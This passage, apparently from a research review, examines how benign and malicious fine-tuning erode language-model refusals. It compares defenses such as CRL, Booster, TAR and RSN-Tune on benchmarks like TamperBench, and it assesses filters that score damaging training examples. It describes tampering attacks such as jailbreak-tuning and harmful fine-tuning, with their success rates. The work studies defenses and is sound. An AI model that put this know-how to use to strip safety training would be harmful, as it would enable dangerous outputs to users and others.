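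The cap can also make a defense look stronger than it is. If harmful settings tend to damage a defended model's general ability, the cap excludes them and the reported harmfulness score falls. This seems to have happened with CRL in an earlier version of the benchmark. Raising the cap from 10% to 20% increased harmfulness by double digits for the CRL model and three Qwen3 models. Some would call it a benefit of the defense that the attacker has to give up ability to get compliance, but this is different from preserving the model's refusals.

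Hossain and colleagues apply the cap only after a search that maximizes harmfulness alone, so a fragile model may have few eligible trials left out of 40. In the earlier version, they also measured ability on only 140 questions. At 44% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about four percentage points, so whether a trial passes can depend on chance.

### Benign scores are worst cases

The search selects the most harmful settings for benign data too. Ordinary users choose settings that make the model good at a task. They have no reason to try 40 combinations and keep the one that erodes safety most. The benign averages are therefore estimates of how bad accidental safety loss could get, and a typical user would probably see less.

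The benchmark therefore reports a maximum even for accidental safety loss, where the average matters more. A defense that usually works can score badly because of one unusual learning rate.

The choice of data is another limitation. BookCorpus contains running text from books, while customers mostly fine-tune on requests and answers. Alpaca and Dolly give a model thousands of examples of doing what the user asks, which is one plausible reason they weaken refusals. BookCorpus contains no such examples, so a defense that preserves refusals during fine-tuning on BookCorpus might not preserve them during fine-tuning on Alpaca.

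### How CRL works and what it prevented

CRL builds on circuit breakers. Its training uses a triplet loss, which compares three internal representations at a time. In its general form,

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\ d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\big)$$

Here d is a distance, a is the representation the model is learning to place, p is one that a should be close to, n is one that a should be far from, and m is a margin. The loss is zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least m. For a harmful request, p comes from other harmful text and n from harmless text. Training therefore gathers harmful requests into a tight cluster, away from everything else. If the model represents all harmful requests in nearly the same way, it has little detail left for answering any particular one.

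CRL is designed to defend against jailbreak prompts and embedding attacks. Unlike Booster or TAR, it does not simulate fine-tuning, so any resistance to fine-tuning is a by-product.

The table compares CRL with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the earlier version of the benchmark, the direct harmful attacks used 64 examples, and jailbreak-tuning used 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful. In the final version, both use 1,350 examples, all harmful.

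| StrongREJECT score after tampering | Undefended | CRL |
|---|---|---|
| Benign average, final version | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Malicious average, final version | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Malicious average, earlier version | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Worst single attack, earlier version | 0.88 | 0.87 |

How much of the safety loss from benign fine-tuning CRL prevented depends on the models' scores before fine-tuning. If both models scored zero, CRL prevented 26% of the loss, and if both scored 0.10, it prevented 36%. If the CRL model scored 0.09 lower than the other, CRL prevented none of the loss, and its model was already safer before fine-tuning.

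The gap of 0.09 is also not very large given how much these scores vary. In the earlier version, the benign averages of the Llama-3-8B models were between 0.41 and 0.62, so the undefended model's score fell by at least 0.06 between versions. Each score is the highest of up to 40 noisy results. The CRL result is a reasonable hint of protection against benign data, but a repeat with other random seeds could shrink the gap considerably.

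The result for malicious tampering is firmer. In the final version, the undefended model refused only 10% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, and the CRL model refused about the same share. Their overall scores were also equal, so the two models' harmful answers must have been about equally specific and convincing. Strong harmful training seems to have removed whatever protection CRL had added.

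Against the weaker attacks in the earlier version, CRL cut the malicious average by 0.25. The embedding attack, which CRL was designed to resist, can account for at most 0.14 of that, because it is one of seven malicious attacks and no score exceeds 1. So CRL must also have given some protection against harmful fine-tuning when the fine-tuning was mild enough. But even then one attack reached 0.87, so CRL would barely have hindered an attacker who tried all of them.

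CRL and RepNoise both change the model's representations of harmful text, yet RepNoise did worse than no defense after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The two results may not conflict, because RepNoise scrambles only the representations of harmful answers, while CRL moves the representation of the harmful request itself, which a model needs to decide whether to refuse. The difference could just as easily come from the data, since the RepNoise test used instructions and the CRL test used books.

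Undefended models can also rank differently on benign and malicious data. In the earlier version, Qwen3-8B had a benign average of 0.34, well below both Llama-3-8B models, but its malicious average of 0.74 was slightly above the pretrained Llama-3-8B's 0.70. Hossain and colleagues aren't sure that the small malicious differences are statistically significant, but Qwen3-8B's advantage on benign data clearly didn't carry over to malicious data.

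### The other released defenses

For the other defended models, the most informative figures are their refusal rates after malicious tampering and their accuracies before it. The refusal rates are from the final version and the accuracies from the earlier one.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro accuracy before tampering |
|---|---|---|
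| Undefended | 10% | 44% |
| CRL | about 9–13% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | about 9–13% | at least 40% |
| Latent adversarial training | about 9–13% | at least 40% |
| ReFAT | about 9–13% | 40% |
| TAR | 38% | 16% |

Four of the five defenses made no visible difference to refusals. Hossain and colleagues conclude that any resistance these four offer must come from something else, such as worse answers to harmful requests. The fifth, TAR, did make a difference, which they take as a sign that safety training can make refusals last longer.

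That comes with a very large loss of accuracy, which leaves TAR at 16% before any tampering. Part of this is a formatting problem, because the model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers even though the prompt asked for one. When a second language model graded the answers by their content, accuracy rose to 24%, still far below the other defenses. The cap doesn't count the accuracy lost to the defense itself, because it compares each model only with its own performance before tampering.

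### How a damaged model can look safe

The StrongREJECT formula multiplies the share of requests answered by the quality of the answers, so a drop in either lowers the score. After malicious tampering, the undefended Llama model's answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings average about 0.95. Multiplying by the 90% of requests the model answered gives 0.85, which matches its average score after malicious tampering. If a defense left the refusal rate at 10% but damaged the model enough that both ratings fell to 2 out of 5, the score would drop to about 0.23. The defense would then seem to have prevented most of the safety loss, even though the model refused no more often than the undefended one.

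A milder version of this appears among the undefended models. After malicious tampering, the smallest pretrained Qwen3 model scored 0.76 and the largest 0.84, although they refused similar shares of requests (12% and 10%). Most of the gap comes from the small model writing worse answers, and Hossain and colleagues warn against interpreting it as resistance to tampering.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, built a separate benchmark that makes the same problem easy to see. They fine-tuned 11 models on harmful data for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each test, they multiplied two numbers:

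$$\text{score}(t)=\text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)$$

Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is the area under this curve over the whole run. A model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time, and one that stays that way for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50.

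TAR came last of the 11 models, with a safety figure of 0.917 and a capability figure of 0.144. The safety figure, which would look excellent on its own, means that TAR answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer at all, which fits the missing letters in TamperBench.

The other two defenses that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested preserved capability but added little protection. On a test of hazardous knowledge, latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and circuit breakers 0.297, compared with 0.316 for an undefended model. These differences mean very little, because each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model was Llama 3.1, while both defenses were built on Llama 3. The score also doesn't measure refusals, and none of the runs used benign data alone.

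### Rebuilding seven defenses

Hossain and colleagues also reimplemented seven defenses so that others can apply them to new models. They checked most of these under conditions close to those in the original papers. The table gives the checks that compare a defended model with an undefended one. The CTRL defense rewrites training data into text that is more predictable to the model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable.

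| Defense | Model | Measure | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Llama-2-7B | StrongREJECT after a LoRA attack | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| CTRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | StrongREJECT after a LoRA attack | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | StrongREJECT, average of five attacks | 0.760 | 0.717 |
| CRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success rate of automated jailbreak prompts | 15% | 5% |

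Booster faced a mild attack, which took the undefended model only to 0.18, so its result is less impressive than it looks. TAR had the hardest test in the table and prevented very little. CTRL's model lost a lot of accuracy on MMLU-Pro because it kept repeating an answer from the examples in the prompt. The same thing happened when Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned on the benign part of CTRL's data without the rewriting, so the benign data was probably responsible.

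Targeted Vaccine prevented harmful answers better than it did in its own paper. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 7% of answers were harmful, compared with the 14.97% Liu and colleagues reported, and accuracy on the user's task was about a point lower. The two runs used nearly the same code but their rates of harmful answers differed by a factor of two, so a gap of a few points between defenses means little.

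Self-degraded defense (SDD) had little effect until its learning rate was 40 times the published one. At that rate, it protected the model against fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples. With 50 or 100 examples, the model lost general ability, roughly as intended.

RSN-Tune, which retrains a small set of neurons tied to safety, is the only one of the seven defenses aimed specifically at benign fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that their version of it, or the original code, lowered the StrongREJECT score after benign fine-tuning.

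### A weaker dose of harmful data

Full-strength attacks defeated almost every defense, including Booster, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a much weaker attack in which only 2% of the data was harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps. They tuned Booster specifically for this test by trying 30 combinations of its settings. On Qwen3-8B, the weaker attack produced a score of 0.56 without a defense and 0.07 with the tuned Booster. If both models started from the same score, Booster prevented at least 87% of the safety loss.

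With batches of 16, as in the main search, 64 steps cover 1,024 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. A run of 1,024 steps on purely harmful data covers 16,384 harmful examples, counting repeats, or about 800 times as many. Booster's penalty is based on a single simulated harmful step, so it's not surprising that Booster withstands about 20 harmful examples but not thousands.

A small share of harmful data doesn't by itself make an attack weak, though. In the earlier version of the benchmark, jailbreak-tuning also used 2% harmful data (100 of 5,000 examples), and it was usually the most damaging attack. The short training in the weakened test probably matters as much as the small share of harmful data. Adding more harmful examples also has diminishing returns. When Hossain and colleagues increased the harmful data in a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 64 examples to 3,000, the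 best score rose only from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

The Booster result is probably somewhat optimistic. The tuning search scored each candidate against one fixed attack, the most harmful weakened run found for the undefended model, and looked for the lowest score. That favors the defender, just as the main search favors the attacker. An attacker who searched again against the tuned Booster might find more damaging settings.

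It also doesn't show that Booster protects against benign data. The defended model scored 0.07, so the benign examples, which made up 98% of the data, did it little harm within 64 steps. But they may have done little harm to the undefended model as well, and the 20 or so harmful examples may have caused most of its rise to 0.56.

The result changes how to read the CRL contrast. Benign fine-tuning took the undefended Llama model to 0.35 and malicious tampering took it to 0.85, so the two tests differ in strength as well as in kind. Booster's success and failure both came on harmful data, which shows that a difference in strength alone can produce the same pattern. CRL did better against the milder attacks in the earlier version, which also suggests that strength matters. However, the benign scores changed between versions too, so the harmful data was probably not the only change. A direct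 test would be to weaken a harmful fine-tuning run until it takes the undefended model to about 0.35, then apply it to the CRL model. If CRL prevented about as much safety loss as it did with BookCorpus, strength would be enough to explain the contrast. If it prevented none, the content of the data would matter too.

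## Do defenses built for ordinary data stop harmful data?

Booster's mixed record on harmful data shows that a defense can look selective just because one test was harder than another. Testing defenses built for benign data on harmful data helps with this problem. If harmful fine-tuning is only a stronger version of benign fine-tuning, a defense built for benign data may be too weak to stop harmful data, but a defense that withstands harmful data should also withstand benign data. A difference in strength therefore could not explain both results if, on the same model, one defense worked only on harmful data and another worked only on benign data.

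Defenses built for benign data have rarely been tested on harmful data. RSN-Tune, which retrains a few safety-related neurons, has weak results even on benign data. Filters that remove the most damaging benign examples do better, and one prevented between 29% and 86% of the safety loss in five experiments. But in the original experiments on these defenses, no defended model was fine-tuned on harmful data or a filtered mixture.

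### RSN-Tune

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, start from the idea that benign fine-tuning damages refusals because some parts of a model handle both safety and ordinary language. They call one row or column of a weight matrix a neuron. A neuron N is important for a request x if setting it to zero changes the layer's output h(x) by at least a threshold ε:

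$$\|h_{\setminus N}(x)-h(x)\|_2 \ge \epsilon$$

RSN-Tune then has four steps:

1. Find the safety neurons, which pass this test for every harmful request in a collection.
2. Run the same test on Wikipedia text to find foundation neurons, which the model needs for language in general.
3. Drop every neuron that is on both lists.
4. Train the remaining safety neurons on a small set of refusals, and leave all other weights unchanged.

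The developer does this before anyone else fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks should then mostly change the foundation neurons and leave the strengthened refusals intact.

Safety neurons make up less than 1% of the parameters. Setting safety neurons to zero in Llama2-7B-Chat, about 0.5% of all neurons, raised its average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, while zeroing randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 6.0%. However, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that directly changing the activations of neurons chosen by this kind of removal test had little effect. Both findings could be right, since a neuron can be necessary for refusal without being enough to cause it.

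The table shows the results after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The fourth column is for a simpler version that retrains all the safety neurons, including those that are also foundation neurons.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after, no defense | ASR after, all safety neurons | ASR after, RSN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

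Math accuracy was almost the same with and without RSN-Tune. If the defended Llama model started with an ASR of 0%, RSN-Tune prevented 37% of its safety loss. The Mistral result depends on the defended model's starting ASR, which Zhao and colleagues don't report. If it was 36%, like the original model's, RSN-Tune prevented 88% of the loss. But in another of their experiments, retraining all the safety neurons lowered Mistral's ASR from 36% to 0%. If RSN-Tune also lowered it to 0%, the defended model's ASR then rose by 41 points and the undefended model's by 43, so RSN-Tune prevented only 5% of the loss.

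Zhao and colleagues say that RSN-Tune's protection is partial because too few safety neurons are free of overlap. RSN-Tune also doesn't freeze any neurons during the user's fine-tuning, so it works only if the user's data barely changes the safety neurons. Harmful examples directly train the model not to refuse, so I would expect RSN-Tune to fail on them. But we would learn little from that failure, because the version that Hossain and colleagues rebuilt for TamperBench didn't help even on benign data.

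### Scoring examples by what they do to the model

Content moderation has nothing to remove from a benign dataset, so a filter for benign data has to estimate how each example would change the model.

He and colleagues estimate this from gradients. As with SEAM, the idea is that a training step on a benign example makes a harmful answer more likely when the two gradients point in similar directions. Their score for a benign example z, whose loss has the gradient g(z), also takes refusals into account:

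$$s(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here g_harm is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. The method scales g(z) to a standard length and uses only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a refusal usually appears. A version that needs less computation compares the model's hidden states on benign and harmful examples instead.

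*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, from May 2026, uses whole training runs as reference points. Fine-tuning on 3,000 harmful examples gives a danger direction, V_danger, which is the resulting change in the weights. DPO on safety preferences gives a safety direction, V_safety. The score, called SQSD, is

$$\text{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|}\cdot\left(\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right)$$

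where ΔW_m(z) is the change to weight matrix m after one training step on z, and the hats mark directions scaled to length 1. Dividing by the length of the change matters because short answers tend to produce large gradients, and would otherwise get high scores whether or not they do damage.

*DataShield*, from June 2026, needs no gradients. It takes 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracts the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. This gives a compliance direction v. The score of a training example is

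$$\text{score}(x)=\big(h(y')-h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

where h(y′) is the average activation for the answer in the dataset and h(y) is the one for the answer the model would have given by itself. To save time, the method replaces h(y) with the activation at the end of the prompt. It uses the single layer that best separates compliance from refusal.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made gradient comparison cheap enough for very large datasets. In their October 2026 method, they compute gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model, compress each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix, and approximate that matrix by two vectors, u and v. The similarity of two examples is then

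$$s(z,z')=\sum_\ell (u_\ell\cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell\cdot v'_\ell)$$

They computed these vectors for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, in about an hour on eight processors. They scored each example by its similarity to groups of unsafe answers but, unlike He and colleagues, did not also compare it with safe ones.

### Highest-scoring, random and lowest-scoring examples

If a score works, the highest-scoring examples should do more damage than random ones, and the lowest-scoring examples should do less. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning on each group. The first four rows use Llama-2-7B-Chat and 100 examples, and the rest use Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 0% for the first model and 12.8% for the second. Llama Guard is a moderation model, used here to rank examples by their predicted probability of being unsafe.

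| Experiment | Score | Data | Highest | Random | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Gradient | Alpaca | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| | Gradient | Dolly | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |
| | Gradient | GSM8K | 53.4% | 41.0% | 19.4% |
| | Hidden states | GSM8K | 18.3% | 41.0% | 47.3% |
| *DataShield* | Compliance direction | Alpaca | 63.8% | 36.8% | 1.5% |
| | Compliance direction | Dolly | 91.0% | 37.0% | 2.0% |
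| | He and colleagues' gradient | Alpaca | 51.3% | 36.8% | 30.0% |
| | He and colleagues' gradient | Dolly | 79.3% | 37.0% | 55.5% |
| | Llama Guard | Alpaca | 43.8% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| | Llama Guard | Dolly | 82.5% | 37.0% | 66.8% |

The gradient score reliably finds damaging examples but is worse at finding safe ones. On Dolly, its lowest-scoring examples did more damage than random ones in both experiments. The hidden-state score ranked GSM8K backwards. The compliance direction found both damaging and safe examples, and training on its lowest-scoring examples left the model safer than it was before that training.

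The SQSD experiments divide each dataset into five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest score to lowest, with no random group for comparison. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the ASR fell steadily from 71.3% for the first group to 2.6% for the last. When the examples were ranked by He and colleagues' gradient score, the ASR was 3.5% for the first group and peaked at 38.7% for the third. The SQSD groups were in the right order in 10 of 12 tests, but that count partly reflects hindsight. The score has to start from a partly trained version of the model, and in three tests the researchers switched to a lower-ranked version after the top-ranked one did not predict the damage consistently.

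The scores also depend on the type of task. He et al. found many lists and math problems among their highest-scoring examples, and rewriting the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. In Dolly, *DataShield* gave high scores to brainstorming and open questions, and low scores to classification and to questions answered from a supplied text. The low scores for classification fit the many runs in which training on film review labeling did almost no damage. A filter may therefore remove the examples a user most needs, such as brainstorming examples when the user wants a model for brainstorming.

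### What removing the worst examples prevents

*DataShield* also tests filtering directly. It draws 10,000 examples from a dataset, removes the 20% with the highest scores, and fine-tunes on the rest.

| Model and data | ASR before | ASR, no filter | ASR, He and colleagues' gradient | ASR, *DataShield* | Share prevented, gradient | Share prevented, *DataShield* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 32.5% | 19% | 58% |
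| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 47.0% | 13% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 17.8% | 14.3% | 55% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% | 1% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 26.8% | 3% | 67% |

The table leaves out Qwen's results on Dolly because the unfiltered figures are identical to another method's figures for Llama 3 on all three sets of test requests, which suggests a copying error.

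Filtering out the worst fifth of the data clearly helps, but the models trained on filtered Dolly still answered about half or more of the harmful requests, so the remaining data also does damage. The results also lack a comparison run with a random 20% removed and a test of how well the filtered models learned their tasks.

Reddy and colleagues include both. They removed 20% of Tulu 3 in several ways and fine-tuned four models on the rest. The attack success rate (ASR) here is for harmful requests followed by text that an attack program optimized against the model.

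| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' gradient | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Removing examples at random made little consistent difference, so the benefit comes from which examples are removed, not from training on less data. Scores on general tests mostly stayed about the same. But the safety tests measure resistance to a jailbreak, which isn't the same as refusing plain requests, and without safety scores from before fine-tuning, we can't calculate what share of the safety loss the filtering prevented.

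Tulu 3 also includes refusals of harmful requests, so it is not purely ordinary task data. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets made for safety training. This may be why removing too much data can cancel the filter's benefit. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the whole dataset, the ASR of Llama 3.2 1B returned to 39.0%, about the same as with no filter.

### How much the text reveals

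The language-model judge in the last table rated the text of each example for safety, much as content moderation does, and it hardly helped the three smaller models. But the text of a benign example can still help predict how much damage it does. The 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated most likely to be unsafe did far more damage than random ones. In the SQSD experiments, a reward model that judged only the text separated the most and least damaging groups by 43.8 points on average, compared with 49.9 for SQSD.

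One reason may be that datasets described as benign contain some mild misbehavior. One of the Dolly examples that *DataShield* ranked highest explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school. A text-based ranking can pick out such examples, although a moderation filter with a normal cutoff would probably let them through. Llama Guard was much worse at finding safe examples, since on Dolly even those it rated least likely to be unsafe did more damage than random ones.

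### Filters and harmful data

Harmful examples should get high scores from all of these filters, because they resemble the harmful references. If a tenth of a dataset were harmful, removing the highest-scoring fifth might remove most of the harmful examples. But it would have to remove nearly all of them, since ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo unsafe in 2023 when it was fine-tuned on them alone. And if more than a fifth of the dataset were harmful, removing a fifth would always leave some harmful examples.

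The closest evidence comes from Bayesian Data Scheduler, which gives less weight to examples that conflict with safety data. It kept harmfulness low even when all the user's data was harmful. However, Hu and colleagues designed it for harmful data, so the result doesn't show whether a defense built for ordinary data would also stop harmful data.

Reddy and colleagues tested their score on one harder kind of data, insecure code. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code, and compared their gradients with those of the harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues calculated how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 50% is chance.

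In a Mistral model, the insecure example scored higher 86.5% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the insecure code, compared with 43.1% before. For a Qwen model, the figures were 60.4% after and 55.2% before. The score can therefore help trace damage afterward, but a filter has to work before fine-tuning, when the score was close to chance. Reddy and colleagues also didn't remove the high-scoring code and retrain.

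Even a good result on mixed data would only partly answer the question. A filter keeps the model from training on harmful examples, so its success would show that the score can identify those examples without testing whether the model stays safe when trained on them.

### Directions shared with harmful training

If ranking benign examples by their similarity to harmful data predicts which ones reduce safety, then part of the safety loss from benign fine-tuning comes from changing the weights in directions that harmful fine-tuning also changes them.

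*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracks this movement during training. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The weights moved the same way in all six combinations of three models and two benign datasets. But the danger direction and the benign movement both come from supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, whereas the safety direction comes from DPO, so some of the shared movement could reflect the training method rather than harm. A direction from fine-tuning on a separate set of harmless answers would be a useful control.

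The shared part may also reflect compliance more than harmful content. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful examples, the least similar examples did as much damage as the most similar (53.1% against 46.6%). The ranking worked only once they subtracted similarity to safe answers. The harmful and safe answers respond to the same requests, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common and leaves mainly the difference between complying and refusing. Reddy and colleagues' filter worked without any safe answers, and SQSD kept most of its power with the danger direction alone. This is at most weak evidence against the compliance explanation, because harmful answers are compliant too.

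Shared directions do not explain all of the damage either. The gradients of random Alpaca examples pointed slightly away from the harmful ones, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04, yet fine-tuning on these examples still raised the ASR from 0% to 13.0%. The low-conflict examples that Guo and colleagues chose did much more damage. These similarities describe only the first training step, so later steps may move toward the harmful direction even when the first does not.

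## Do the differences show that the two kinds of erosion have different mechanisms?

Comparing gradients shows that benign and harmful fine-tuning overlap, but not how much of the damage they have in common. Defenses can provide further evidence, because if a defense prevents the safety loss from one kind of data but not the other, the two kinds must differ in whatever the defense acts on. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) seems to be such a defense, since it lowered harmfulness after benign fine-tuning but made no difference after malicious tampering.

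The differences are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they seem, because one mechanism acting at two strengths could produce the CRL pattern and several similar ones. A few results are harder to explain this way, but they come from single runs or from comparisons in which the defense changed along with the dataset.

### Dissociations in neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists have argued about this kind of inference since the 1950s. When a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, they call the pattern a dissociation. According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), Hans-Lukas Teuber warned in 1955 that such a pattern is weak evidence for separate systems. In his example, damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Those areas might handle sight and not touch, or they might handle both, with sight more vulnerable to damage.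 Teuber therefore looked for a double dissociation, in which another patient, injured elsewhere, shows the opposite pattern.

The memory patients HM and KF are a standard example. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order. KF had a severe head injury and could recall only the first of two digits, but learned new material normally. Most psychologists had believed that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. KF's results were evidence against this, and Davies reports that they shifted support toward models with a separate route into long-term memory.

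For fine-tuning, the two tasks are staying safe under benign data and staying safe under harmful data. CRL shows a one-way dissociation between them, but difficulty alone may explain it, because harmful data is usually the harder test. Davies cites neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This pattern, which Shallice calls a resource artefact, doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, since rare words are harder to read.

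A double dissociation can appear even when two processes share most of their mechanism. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the reverse allergy. People digest both foods in the same system, and only some late chemical step differs, but someone who knew nothing about anatomy might conclude that the systems are separate. Benign and harmful fine-tuning could likewise change a model in almost the same way, apart from one small component that a particular defense happens to protect. Davies concludes that a double dissociation can support one explanation over another but never proves it.

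### One mechanism at two doses

Suppose every fine-tuning run pushes a model toward compliance, and safety fails once the push exceeds a threshold. Benign data pushes the model by 1 unit and harmful data by 3, and the undefended model's threshold is 0.8.

| Model | Threshold | Benign data (push of 1) | Harmful data (push of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.8 | Safety fails | Safety fails |
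| Moderate defense | 2 | Stays safe | Safety fails |
| Strong defense | 4 | Stays safe | Stays safe |

The moderate defense reproduces the CRL pattern even though both datasets act on the model in the same way. The same explanation fits Booster, which stopped a weak harmful run but not strong ones. It could also explain why gradient projection (A-GEM) did worse once a tenth of the data was harmful, without assuming that harmful data creates a contradiction that benign data doesn't.

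Real scores are graded, so a more general version of the model is

$$H = F(x - t)$$

where H is harmfulness after fine-tuning, x is the size of the push, t is the threshold that the defense sets, and F is any function that never decreases. An attack success rate (ASR) also has a ceiling, which exaggerates the contrast. Say the ASR climbs steadily from 0% at the threshold to 100% at one unit past it. Benign data then takes the undefended model to 20% and the moderately defended one to 0%. Harmful data takes both to 100%. The defense prevents all of the benign erosion and, by this measure, none of the harmful erosion, even though it absorbed the same amount of push in both cases.

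There is some evidence that benign datasets differ in how much they erode safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, once with the datasets' own answers and once with answers the model had written itself. The self-written answers eroded safety much less, and one pass over the self-written Dolly answers made the model slightly safer. The training procedure was the same, so the damage seems to depend on how far the answers differ from what the model would already produce.

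### What a single scale cannot produce

In the threshold model, a defense that stops the larger push also stops the smaller one, because a threshold above 3 is also above 1. The ranking of two defenses also can't reverse between datasets, because the one with the higher threshold does at least as well on all of them. The full fine-tuning runs on SST2 fit this. At all three poison ratios, VAA did best, followed by Booster, Vaccine and plain safety training.

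A change of rank would therefore count against the threshold model, but it wouldn't rule out a single kind of push, because defenses may respond to the same push in different ways. For example, suppose an undefended model's ASR is 30% after a push of 1 and 90% after a push of 3. Defense A completely blocks every push below 2 and has no effect on larger ones. Defense B halves the damage from any push.

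| Model | ASR after a push of 1 | ASR after a push of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30% | 90% |
| Defense A | 0% | 90% |
| Defense B | 15% | 45% |

A is better on the weak data and B on the strong data, even though there is only one mechanism. Shallice found the same problem with a common definition of double dissociation. Two patients with damage to the same system, one mild and one severe, can differ in which of two tasks they do better, if performance on the tasks declines at different rates.

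A stricter test compares datasets instead of defenses. Suppose dataset X does more damage than dataset Y to a model with defense A, but less damage than Y to a model with defense B. If a larger push never makes a model safer, then

$$H_A(X) > H_A(Y) \;\Rightarrow\; x_X > x_Y, \qquad H_B(X) < H_B(Y) \;\Rightarrow\; x_X < x_Y$$

They can't both be true, so the two datasets must differ in something besides the size of the push. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove the equivalent result for experiments on visual awareness. If two measures depend only on the same quantity and never fall as it rises, no change in conditions can raise one and lower the other.

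### RepNoise, LoX and pruning

RepNoise's results don't fit the threshold model. RepNoise reduced the safety loss from identity-shifting data but increased the loss from Alpaca, even though Alpaca had the weaker effect on safety.

The RepNoise result does not fail the stricter test, because identity-shifting data did more damage than Alpaca both with and without RepNoise. A single push could produce this result if RepNoise made refusals slightly easier to lose, which matters most after a small push, and made harmful answers less harmful, which matters most after a large one. This explanation needs two components in the model, one for refusing and one for writing harmful text, but only one kind of fine-tuning damage. The result is also uncertain because it comes from one run per condition with unusual settings.

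The defenses change rank more clearly in the LoX tests. Mixing safety examples into the data did slightly better than LoX on Alpaca and Dolly, but far worse on explicitly harmful examples. One pair of datasets also fails the stricter test, because identity-shifting data left a higher ASR than explicitly harmful data with LoX (42.3% against 9%) but a much lower one with safety examples (14% against 57%).

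Those numbers would be strong evidence if the defense had been equally strong in each run, but the share of safety examples was about three times as high in the identity-shifting data, and the 42.3% is an average of three very different runs. Both datasets are also attacks, so even a clear reversal between them would show only that attacks can differ in kind, not that ordinary data differs from either.

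Pruning gives a more specific reason to suspect that the mechanisms differ. Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful answers from models, then fine-tuned both the original and pruned versions on Dolly for one pass. The table gives their StrongREJECT scores after fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 ± 0.040 | 0.036 ± 0.008 | 88% |
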